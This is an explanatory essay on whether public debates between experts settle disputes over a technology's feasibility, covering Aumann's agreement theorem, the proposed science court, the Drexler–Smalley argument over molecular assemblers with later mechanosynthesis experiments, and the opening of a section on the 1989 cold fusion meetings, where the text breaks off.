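# Do public debates between experts settle whether a transformative technology is feasible?

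## What counts as settling a dispute

A feasibility claim is a claim that something can or cannot be built or done under known physical, biological or engineering limits. Scientists and engineers have debated many such claims in public, usually before anyone could run the deciding test. Funders and regulators have to act on expert advice while a technology is still a proposal. For example, Congress had to decide whether to pay for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, although nobody could try the shield against a real attack. In *Contemplating a Science Court*, the information scientist Eugene Garfield used the initiative to separate whether such a system would work from whether the country should want one.

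One common response to expert disagreement is a staged debate, in which named opponents argue opposite sides before an audience, live or in print. Organisers generally hope for convergence, a measurable narrowing of the gap between the beliefs of people who disagreed. They may instead get entrenchment, in which the gap stays the same or widens and the parties become surer of their own side.

### Three kinds of claim

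People debating new technology tend to mix three kinds of claim, and a listener can change their mind about one but not the others.

The first question is whether the technology is feasible. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued over whether anyone could build a molecular assembler, a machine that would put objects together molecule by molecule. Gil Kalai and Aram Harrow argued over whether noise would always prevent a large quantum computer from working. Disputes about speed are related. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano all expected AI to pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but they disagreed about how fast this transition, known as AI takeoff, would be.

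Experts can also disagree about how likely and how large a technology's harms are, and about whether it is worth pursuing. The long argument over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties such as easier spread, mixes these questions with feasibility. Two virologists could agree that an experiment is possible and on the odds of a laboratory leak, but still disagree about whether the knowledge justifies the risk. No measurement would settle that disagreement, because it is about what to value.

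Within each kind, one side is also easier to prove than the other. A working device proves that the device is possible, but a hundred failed attempts don't rule out that the next design will work. The same is true of claims of harm. The sociologist Mazur (1981) gave the example of an accusation that apple juice is harmful. To reject it, judges would need evidence that the juice has no effect on any conceivable form of illness or death. Its defenders could honestly report, at most, that they looked for certain harms and did not find them. So people who argue that something is impossible or harmless can be right for decades without being able to settle the dispute.

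### Whose beliefs change, and how anyone would know

Debaters are the least likely to change their positions publicly, because they have staked their reputations on them. The opinions of other experts matter more for later laboratory work, and those of the public and funders matter more for budgets and rules. A debate can persuade one of these groups but not the others, so asking who won is of little use without specifying which group is judging.

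Organisers of live debates, including several on the dangers of AI, often poll the same audience on the motion at the start and at the end. They may then name the winner by swing, the change in each side's share. A side can therefore win while most of the audience still disagrees with it. If 65% favour the motion at the start, 15% oppose it and 20% are undecided, and the closing vote is 68% to 32%, the opponents win by a swing of 17 points to 3. The vote also records only the views that people who chose to attend held that night.

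Stated probabilities carry more information. In one project the organisers paid AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) to persuade each other, and recorded their probabilities along the way. Even with probabilities, whether two people have moved closer can depend on the scale. If one person moves from 20% to 10% and another from 1% to 0.5%, the gap has halved in percentage points, but the first still thinks the event twenty times as likely as the second does.

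Surveys reach the wider profession, but if different people respond the second time, the results can look like a change of mind. Financial decisions are harder to fake than stated opinions. A grant agency that stops funding a field has changed its view in a way that counts, whatever its officials say. Bets make overconfidence costly, as in the judged debate over the origin of COVID-19, where the parties staked money on the verdict. But a bet mostly shows what people believed when they made it, and the loser can pay and still believe the same thing.

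A debate has settled a dispute only if somebody recorded beliefs before and after it, the change lasted, and no new experiment explains the change better than the debate does. People are bad at remembering what they used to think, so recollections of having been persuaded are weak evidence. An audience that returns to its earlier views within a month was not firmly convinced. Experimental results also often arrive during a debate. At the May 1989 meetings on cold fusion, scientists presented new measurements along with their criticisms, so anyone who credits the rhetoric has to show that the measurements alone would not have changed people's minds. Passing this test shows that the debate produced agreement, but the people who agree may still be wrong.

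### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

Stubborn disagreement among experts is strange in theory. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Each then learns different things and arrives at a new probability, the posterior. Their posteriors are common knowledge if each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann proved that under these conditions the two posteriors must be equal.

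Two engineers, for example, both start at 50% on whether a design will work, and each privately runs an independent test that gives the correct answer 80% of the time. One gets a pass and moves to 80%, and the other gets a fail and moves to 20%. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out the other's test result without a description of the test. The pass multiplies the odds by four and the fail divides them by four, so both return to 50%.

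The general proof starts with the set of all states of the world that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. Because the first person's opinion is common knowledge, she would hold the same probability, *p*, in every one of those states, so the probability given the whole set is also *p*. The same reasoning gives *q* for the second person. Both are averaging over the same set with the same prior, so *p* = *q*. With more complicated evidence, a single exchange may not be enough, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later proved that when the possibilities are finite, two such reasoners who keep announcing their updated probabilities eventually reach the same one.

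The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson drew the uncomfortable conclusion in *Are Disagreements Honest?* In a passage on Econlib, they call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", which a reasonable listener should weigh as evidence. They also grant that Aumann's assumptions are strong.

Real experts violate most of the theorem's conditions. A chemist and a physicist may have different priors about the same machine, in which case the theorem does not apply. Experts rarely state a number, and nobody calculates exactly how decades of reading should change their estimate. The common knowledge condition also fails, most severely in public debates. One engineer's estimate of 80% will move another only if he believes that she is sincere and reasoned well, but everyone in the hall knows that a speaker who has agreed to argue one side is presenting a case.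 A debate can therefore share evidence and sometimes expose a crux, a question whose answer would change a party's mind about the main dispute. It does much less to resolve different priors, and the format gives each side a reason to discount what the other reports.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", the most ambitious plan for making debate useful to governments. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces it to Kantrowitz's concern with "mixed decisions", in which a government faces a scientific question and a moral or political one together, often before scientists agree. Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committee, whose members often had preconceived ideas and were not accountable to the public. He wanted to split the scientific part of the decision from the political part, keep judges separate from advocates,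 and publish the findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the plan.

Mazur had arrived at nearly the same scheme on his own. As Mazur (1993) recalls it in *The Science Court*, the judges could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they would have no special standing to decide how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member, and *Science* published its interim report that year. The proposed court would invite interested groups to nominate advocates and choose among them much as an agency chooses contractors. The advocates would first submit statements of fact, and those that neither side disputed would go straight into the record. The rest would go to a public hearing, where the advocates could cross-examine each other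 before a referee, who would be a scientist advised by a lawyer. The judges would be established scientists from fields next to the disputed one, so that they could follow the evidence but would not have already taken a side. Their report would list the agreed statements, give findings on the contested ones, and identify the questions that could not yet be answered for lack of evidence. The judges could suggest research but would leave policy to others.

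*Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes the task force's members, who wrote that they had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". They wanted a defensible technical basis for decisions that could not wait. But the journalist Daniel Greenberg popularised the name "science court", which Mazur thinks did damage from the start because it suggested the kind of authority that had tried Galileo.

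About 250 people attended a public meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic but had endorsed a trial of it by the time she left. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also backed a trial.

Jurs collects several complaints from the critics. Barry Casper, a physicist, argued that choosing which questions are significant already involves political judgement. Richard Talbott doubted that the court could find impartial judges, since anyone competent to follow the dispute would probably hold firm views on it. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought that adversarial procedure secures a fair hearing but does little to find the truth. Others feared that verdicts would become official doctrine and deprive minority views of funding.

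The first complaint has lasted longest, and *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor 1993) states it most precisely. Cranor, a philosopher, looked at how scientists decide whether a chemical causes cancer. A study can count as positive or negative on the same data, depending on the threshold for statistical significance. A strict threshold makes scientists less likely to condemn a safe chemical but more likely to clear a dangerous one. Researchers prefer a strict threshold because they do not want false findings in the literature, but a public health agency may have good reason to prefer a looser one. Cranor thought that if the court refused to choose a threshold, opposing scientists might agree on little more than the tumour counts in the animals.

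Mazur called the objection a red herring. He had run a small trial at Syracuse University on whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines endanger health. The two sides had appeared at the same regulatory hearings during three years of controversy but had never dealt with each other directly. Mazur asked Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, the scientists who warned of a hazard, to list their factual claims. He sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found it much improved. Kantrowitz held similar hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the chemical leak at Love Canal and on whether the missile shield was feasible. Mazur reports that opponents in these exercises disagreed about far fewer facts than anyone had supposed.

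I think both men are right here about different things, and the report's test shows where.

Mazur's trials are decent evidence that opponents can word a factual question without bringing policy into it. Cranor's worry is about how much evidence should be enough to answer the question. The trials are weak evidence of persuasion. Mazur was a proponent of the idea, he stopped the Syracuse exercise before any hearing, and he reports no measure of what anyone believed about the hazard before or after. A shorter list of disputed facts is useful, but two people can agree on most of the facts and still hold opposite conclusions.

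Mazur found that the facts that stayed in dispute were always ones that existing data could not resolve. He concluded, to his surprise, that the judges were unnecessary, because the honest verdict would nearly always be that neither side had proved its case. He would have kept a referee and turned the court into a form of mediation.

He also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted the procedure and the winning side always had to be pushed into it. The nearest thing to a full test fits this pattern. In the 1970s two utilities were building a 400-kilovolt line across farmland in west-central Minnesota, and in early 1977 the governor suggested a science court. According to MNopedia's *power line controversy*, a state agency had already rejected the claims of harm to health, and in September 1977 the state's supreme court let construction proceed. That December the protesters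 were still calling for a science court in their newsletter. A mediator opened negotiations, but the parties never agreed on terms, and the attempt was over by the spring of 1978. A verdict on health might not have changed much, because many farmers also objected to giving up land for 180-foot towers that got in the way of irrigation and crop spraying. Vandals brought down sixteen of the towers between 1978 and 1983.

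By then the plan had lost its sponsor. Both presidential candidates had endorsed the principle in 1976, but the Carter White House had other priorities and the national experiment never took place. Kantrowitz blamed politicians, who he said did not want an institution that might be hard to control. The only source for the plan's two claimed successes is Kantrowitz himself. He said the threat of a science court had brought the parties in a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50 into talks, after which professional societies changed their recommendation. He also said federal officials had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

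Science courts still have supporters. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* recommends using them alongside citizens' juries to restore confidence in experts. In a 2022 Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, the political theorist rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between fact and value, arguing that nobody can debate the science separately from how people intend to use it.

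## Molecular assemblers: Drexler against Smalley

In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed an argument between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over whether a molecular assembler was physically possible. Both men were enthusiastic about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, and each thought the other was damaging the field. Their argument was mainly about feasibility, one of the three kinds of claim, but their fears about danger and funding shaped how they argued.

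### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make a new molecule by mixing ingredients in a liquid, where molecules collide at random and react wherever their structure allows. In 1981, Drexler first published his idea of having a machine position the molecules instead. In this process, called mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a half-built object and press it there until a bond formed. Keeping the molecule away from other places where it could react would prevent most unwanted reactions.

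Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who took up Drexler's ideas, simulated one such reaction with a colleague and described it in the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* A tool with a carbon atom at its end approaches a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, and the carbon bonds to the pair. The tool turns 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two bonds to the carbon, then pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the carbon on the diamond. A machine with a full set of such tools could, in principle, build up a solid object.

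Drexler's two best-known books describe rather different machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for the public, he imagined assemblers that could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern" and copy themselves. He thought they could transform medicine and open up the solar system, and he warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, is a technical book about a desktop factory in which small arms would join molecules and pass the parts along conveyors to larger arms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later assessed the idea, lists his estimates that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, that the system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and that a set of such factories could double itself in the same time.

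### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Chemists had doubted this for years. Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) had opened an earlier four-part printed debate under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". But Smalley was a far more prominent opponent. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and he was a leading advocate of the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative.

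In September 2001 Smalley published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in *Scientific American*. The subtitle gave "never" as the simple answer to how soon the world would see Drexler's robots. Smalley had two main objections. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a machine would need many arms to control a reaction, because it would have to hold the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was adding. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit into the space where the reaction happens. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the arm that carried it and might not come off.

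Smalley also worried that talk of danger threatened public support for the field, as Baum (2003) explained in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a gloomy essay about the future in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton had written a thriller about nanotechnology, *Prey*, in 2002.

Drexler replied in April 2003 with an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded. The magazine reprinted it as the first of four letters. Smalley wrote the second, Drexler the third, and Smalley wrote the last.

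### The exchange, objection by objection

In his letter, Drexler called the fingers a straw man, since he had never proposed a machine that used them. He noted that enzymes, which speed up reactions in living things, and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, position molecules precisely without fingers. Smalley took this as a concession that an assembler with fingers was impossible. He then extended the objection to larger building blocks, which he said would need even more fingers because they have more atoms to control. Drexler answered that the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing has to hold each one.

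That answer meets the objection. Ordinary chemistry works without gripping individual atoms, and a machine that only chooses where two molecules meet doesn't need to grip atoms either. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who became the most detailed critic of Drexler's programme, agreed on this point. In an interview covered in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis.

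Smalley's better objection was that a robot arm could not control the reaction it caused. He wrote that bringing two molecules together does not determine what they will do, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path from the starting arrangement to the product, and an arm that can move in only a few directions cannot steer them along it. He accepted that the arm would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want."

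Drexler had already written that an engineer who got the wrong product would change the positions, reactants or neighbouring groups of atoms, or pick a different product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and products that worked would be anything but "a very, very short list".

Drexler explained what to do when a reaction failed, but not how often another would work in its place. Smalley offered no evidence that few reactions would work. The number of reliable reactions was the closest thing they had to a crux. If many different reactions worked reliably, most of Smalley's case would collapse. If only a handful did, a machine limited to a few materials might still be possible, but a factory that could make almost anything would not.

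The argument about water began with Drexler's remark on enzymes. Smalley said he could believe in a machine that used enzymes, but asked where it would get them, how it would pick the right one and how it would detect that one had broken. He added that enzymes only work in water, so the machine could not make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He said any dry chemistry it used instead would be "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and asked Drexler to describe it.

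Drexler replied that his factories contained no enzymes, which he had cited as evidence that molecules can be positioned without fingers. In the factory, conveyors and arms would bring the reactants together, and groups of atoms built around the reaction site would perform some of a solvent's functions. This answered the question about where the enzymes came from, but it described the new chemistry in little detail. He gave general principles and referred readers to *Nanosystems*, and the only specific reaction in his reply was in an illustration.

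In his last letter Smalley insisted that a precise tool would have to be much like an enzyme and that "any such system will need a liquid medium." The Foresight Institute later pointed out that he was wrong about known enzymes. In 1984 Zaks and Klibanov had reported in *Science* that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water, and that some act on vapours with no liquid present. This doesn't refute Smalley's conclusion that a dry tool could not make steel. Because he had the last letter, the correction appeared only on a website run by Drexler's side.

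Smalley and Drexler were often discussing different machines. Smalley attacked the self-replicating "nanobot" of *Engines of Creation* (1986), while Drexler defended the desktop factory of *Nanosystems* (1992), which he said had "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Drexler's complaint that Smalley had misrepresented him was only partly fair. As Moriarty later pointed out, the earlier book has a passage headed "Universal Assemblers", in which Drexler promised machines able to use almost any reactive molecule that chemists use. Drexler also wrote in that book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. Smalley was entitled to attack the 1986 machine, since it was the one the public had heard of, but he was wrong to treat that attack as a refutation of the 1992 design.

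Smalley closed by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on being a "nanogeek". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. The charge has no bearing on whether the machines could work. Drexler had addressed the policy question in his first letter, arguing that the dangers made research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that false reassurance would cause a backlash later.

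### What neither offered, and whom the exchange moved

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, and Smalley asked for an account of the chemistry. Neither proposed an experiment whose result both would accept. *Nanosystems* contained an obvious candidate: removing a single hydrogen atom from a surface by touching it with a tool that binds hydrogen more strongly. Smalley's "most of the time" could have been defined as a success rate for that reaction. By 2003 nobody had managed it even once, and the instruments for the test took another two decades to develop, whereas other laboratories could check the 1989 cold fusion claim within weeks.

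Nobody measured what readers believed before and after the exchange. Merkle, in the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, tallied the eight letters that the magazine printed the following month. Five supported molecular manufacturing (the name Drexler now preferred for his programme), one clearly opposed it and two seemed sceptical. Merkle sided with Drexler, and people who write to magazines are a poor sample of chemists. The New Atlantis, a journal whose editors wanted the government to study Drexler's ideas, described the two men as talking past each other.

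The exchange may have helped official bodies dismiss molecular assemblers. In 2004 a panel of Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that anyone could build them. According to Open Philanthropy, the report's two pages on the subject cited only the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper Drexler had co-written and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides.

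About ten years later Nick Beckstead, who had once worked alongside Drexler at Oxford, interviewed Drexler, Moriarty and three others for his Open Philanthropy assessment. None of them suggested the exchange was conclusive. They generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about which materials it could use and how to develop it. Drexler and his ally Chris Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to change society might take a decade, given enough money and agreement on the approach. The other three thought it was further off. Drexler blamed the slow progress on the lack of consensus, while the physicist Richard Jones mostly blamed the difficulty of the science.

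### The feasibility study that Congress dropped

President Bush signed the nanotechnology research act on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange appeared. The act put federal spending on course to pass a billion dollars a year by 2008. An earlier version of the bill had ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if the idea held up. The New Atlantis reported that the final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists had already achieved this, so there was little left to learn about whether it was feasible.

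Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies working on more conventional nanotechnology. The group's president mocked this as a conspiracy theory, but another of its officials had already told a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. Congress finished with the bill in November, so the letters printed on 1 December cannot have caused the change. The direct evidence is of lobbying, though Smalley's earlier article may have made the request easier to grant.

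Congress eventually got a review of the question in 2006. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, spent four pages of *A Matter of Size*, its first three-yearly review of the national initiative, on whether site-specific chemistry could support large-scale manufacturing. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. Theorists could calculate figures for a future factory, but the committee thought nobody could yet reliably predict its range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency.

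Smalley and Drexler had disputed those quantities. Smalley limited the range of reactions to a short list, and Drexler put the speed at a million operations a second. The committee therefore supported neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's view that existing analysis had already established feasibility. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to laboratory measurements. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* presents the review as a call for experiments, which is accurate but incomplete.

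### Moriarty, Phoenix and Jones

A quieter argument had started by then. Moriarty worked at the University of Nottingham, where his group moved single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, instruments that bring a very sharp tip to within a few atoms' width of a surface. Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had heard of criticisms that Moriarty made at a public event in London and wrote to ask for details. Jones, who had appeared at the same event, published news of Moriarty's eight-page answer in December 2004 on his blog, in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*

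Moriarty focused his criticism on a plan by Merkle's collaborator Robert Freitas for making the first diamond-building tool. The tool molecule would sit on a surface while a diamond crystal grew on it in the shape of an upside-down pyramid, which would serve as a handle. Moriarty pointed out that earlier experimenters had grown diamond from seed molecules, but not in the shape of inverted pyramids. Phoenix pointed to a second option, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and plucking it off. Moriarty replied that Freitas himself had called the resulting tool inferior, because nobody could control the position, orientation or number of the molecules that stuck to the tip. He also noted that the reaction succeeded only about 20% of the time in simulation.

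Moriarty had a wider objection about materials. Atoms at the surface of a solid have fewer neighbours than those inside, so they often shift and bond to each other in new patterns, which chemists call surface reconstruction. Diamond covered with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces that stay regular and unreactive enough for a machine to work on one site at a time. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen it cleverly, but that the choice undermined the claim that the method would work for nearly everything else. His objection gives a physical reason for Smalley's short list.

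The fat fingers objection also came back in a better form than in the 2003 exchange, because the dispute was now about a particular distance and a particular shape. In one reaction drawn in *Nanosystems*, two tools approach the same hydrogen atom at right angles, with their target points less than a nanometre apart. Moriarty argued that even a tip only a nanometre in radius would be too wide. Hal Finney, a reader of the blog, objected that the drawing showed a mature technology and that nobody should judge it by the tips available in 2005.

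Jones posted the full 56-page correspondence in January 2005. In the comments on the follow-up post, Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Moriarty wrote that the debate and his closer reading of *Nanosystems* had "firmed up" his opposition to Drexler's vision. But Moriarty and Freitas also agreed to keep working on the basic reactions in private, "in a spirit of collaboration rather than as a debate", and to submit any significant results for publication whichever way they came out. Their arrangement was close to an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design tests to decide between their views. Moriarty said he would try one or two steps in his laboratory if somebody found a plausible mechanism, but that even a success would not lead to a rush of further advances.

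Jones's position lay between the two camps. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that the 1992 book contained no obvious errors and broke no physical laws. Living cells already prove that molecular machines are possible. But he doubted that anyone should build them like shrunken gears and conveyors, because at that scale surfaces stick together strongly and heat shakes every part. Many vital components in the book were also "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. Drexler's supporters tended to say that if one reaction failed they would try another. Jones replied that each failure shrank the range of things the factory could make. Phoenix's organisation had written that a working fabricator could plausibly arrive within a decade. Jones called this timeline "highly implausible", and no fabricator arrived in that decade.

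Jones and Moriarty then helped to bring the question to a live audience at a summer school for surface scientists in Nottingham on 26 August 2005. J. Storrs Hall and David Forrest defended Drexler's hard, dry machinery against Jones and Saul Tendler, who favoured designs borrowed from biology. Moriarty (2005) introduced the published transcript in *Nanotechnology*. Audience members asked about friction, contamination and the accuracy of the simulations. Moriarty asked whether anyone had yet done a single mechanosynthesis experiment, and the writer for IEEE Spectrum, who watched the recording, was not sure that Moriarty got an answer. Moriarty mentioned no vote in his introduction. He concluded that computer-controlled chemistry on single molecules was a valid idea, that the claim to make virtually anything was "fundamentally flawed", and that no experimental programme existed to develop the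 basic steps.

### The critic's experiments

In 2008 a British research council awarded Moriarty £1.53 million over five years to test whether the reactions that Freitas and Merkle had calculated for diamond would work. Nanofactory Collaboration (2008), the pair's own press release, welcomed the award and listed both men among the project's partners. One postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students were to use new low-temperature microscopes in a very high vacuum. Freitas and Merkle, who stood to gain most from a success, had given Moriarty, a sceptic, their predictions to check.

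The diamond work went badly. By the time of the interview covered by IEEE Spectrum, Moriarty's results on silicon were more promising. In 2011 his group reported that it could flip a pair of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other using only mechanical force. The flip showed control over a single bond but did not add or remove an atom. Moriarty said he was still sceptical about building large objects from arbitrary materials.

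The hydrogen reaction finally worked in an industrial laboratory, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which has published papers co-written by Freitas and Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope maps a surface by moving a sharp metal tip across it and measuring the small current that crosses the gap. Nobody can be sure how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so its chemistry is unpredictable. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of tip and sample. They scattered tall, identical molecules over a silicon surface and lowered a clean, flat silicon chip towards them. Each molecule acts as a tip that maps the chip and can then react with the spot it has mapped.

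The molecule is a small cage on three legs, with two carbon atoms and an iodine atom at the top. The team used a voltage to remove the iodine, which left a highly reactive end called an ethynyl radical. They lined this up with one hydrogen atom on the chip, set the voltage to zero, and brought the two together in steps until the hydrogen moved across, which it did in 27 of 28 trials. In 2005 Moriarty had called the ethynyl tool the most basic one in the scheme and complained that nobody had demonstrated it. He refused to count experiments that pulled hydrogen off with an electric field. The Ottawa result meets his standard, although on silicon rather than diamond.

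The company's next papers dealt with adding atoms, which is harder. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes removing two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site and then pressing the molecule against it. The molecule left its pair of carbon atoms there in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Nine such placements made an X of 18 carbon atoms. The team also added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four should succeed about 70% of the time.

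On bare silicon without prepared sites, the result looked more like Smalley's prediction. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. This limited them to about five steps in a row when building a particular structure. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced one of its germanium atoms with carbon, which holds the end of the tool more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

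These results support Drexler's reply to Smalley about wrong products. The Ottawa researchers changed the neighbouring atoms in one case and the tool in the other, and the unwanted reactions became rare or disappeared. The results also count against Smalley's claim that such precise chemistry needs a liquid and something like an enzyme, since the tool was a fairly simple molecule in a vacuum. Smalley died in 2005 and never saw them. So far, though, the reactions are limited to removing hydrogen, adding carbon pairs and removing silicon, all on one type of silicon surface. All three papers come from one company, which has filed patents and wants to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as company property.

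This is still very far from a factory. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. The researchers work at or below 77 kelvin, about −196 °C, and have to find a new tool molecule after each transfer. Even 163 successes in a row could still occur with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. At Drexler's million operations a second, that rate would mean close to 20,000 errors a second in every device.

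## Cold fusion: the meetings of May 1989

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons, of the University of Utah, and Martin Fleischmann, of Southampton in England, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass jar at room temperature. Unlike a molecular assembler in 2003, the jar could be tested. A chemistry department could build a version of it in a day, and hundreds of laboratories tried. Scientists argued over the results at two meetings that May, and the first, in Baltimore, often gets credit for settling the question.

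### The jar and the heat

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so fusion normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Researchers often use deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. Heavy water is water made with deuterium.

Pons and Fleischmann filled a small cell with heavy water and a lithium salt, put in a palladium rod surrounded by platinum wire, and ran a current between the two metals. The current split the heavy water and drove deuterium into the palladium, which can hold nearly one deuterium atom for each palladium atom. They believed the deuterium nuclei packed into the metal were fusing.

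Their main evidence was heat. According to *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, a June 1989 news report in *Physics Today*, they claimed more than 10 watts of excess heat (heat beyond the power they supplied) from each cubic centimetre of palladium, for over 120 hours. One morning they found that a rod had melted. Cheves Walling, a chemist at Utah, said this was more heat than all the stored deuterium could give off by burning. But the pair had calculated the ratio of output to break-even in three ways, and only one gave figures well above 100%.

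Pons and Fleischmann went public early because they feared a rival, Steven Jones. Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, had been detecting a few neutrons from similar cells, though no heat. They also sent a paper to *Nature*, but when the editor, John Maddox, asked for more details, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew it. Their short paper in a specialist journal left out much of what another laboratory would need to copy the work.

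### The missing neutrons

Physicists could check the claim against known nuclear reactions with a short calculation. Two deuterium nuclei fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally likely. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases about 3.3 million electronvolts. The other produces a proton and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and releases about 4 million. The average is about 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule a second, so one watt of heat needs about 1.7 trillion reactions a second. Since half of them release a neutron, each watt should come with about 0.85 trillion neutrons a second.

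A cubic centimetre of palladium producing 10 watts by fusion should have given off more than 8 trillion neutrons a second. Pons and Fleischmann reported about 10,000, nearly a billion times too few. In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, David Goodstein (1994) recalled that a veteran nuclear physicist, a colleague at Caltech, put the point more bluntly to him on the evening of the announcement: "If it were true, they'd both be dead."

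Pons and Fleischmann knew about the mismatch and attributed most of the heat to "a hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes". Chemists at Utah suggested that the nuclei were forming ordinary helium-4, with the metal absorbing the energy. In known physics, fusion produces helium-4 only about once in a million times and releases a powerful gamma ray, which nobody had seen. Physicists found the idea hard to accept because, as Goodstein explained, a newly fused nucleus breaks up about a billion times faster than anything can happen in a metal crystal, so the crystal has no time to affect the outcome. The nuclei also had to be about ten times closer together than in a deuterium molecule to fuse at anything like the necessary rate.

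The calculation rules out ordinary deuterium fusion as the source of the heat, but it does not show that there was no heat. The dispute therefore came to depend on whether Pons and Fleischmann had measured the temperature and power of their cells correctly.

### Results in hand before Baltimore

The best-documented attempt to copy the experiment began at Caltech the day after the announcement. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), in Caltech's own *Engineering & Science*, describes how two junior chemists started a cell with wire from their laboratory. Their supervisor, Nathan Lewis, gave them one day to try it. He soon began working with the physicist Charles Barnes, whose laboratory had a neutron detector about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's.

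Without a recipe, they guessed the liquid's ingredients wrong more than once before a faxed copy of the Utah paper reached them around the end of March. They then matched the amount of palladium, the current and the shape of the electrodes, and ran a cell for more than 450 hours without finding neutrons or gamma rays. They also cast their own palladium because of a rumour that casting was the secret. In the last week of April they built a replica of the Utah cell from newspaper photographs of Pons holding it, judging its size from his finger.

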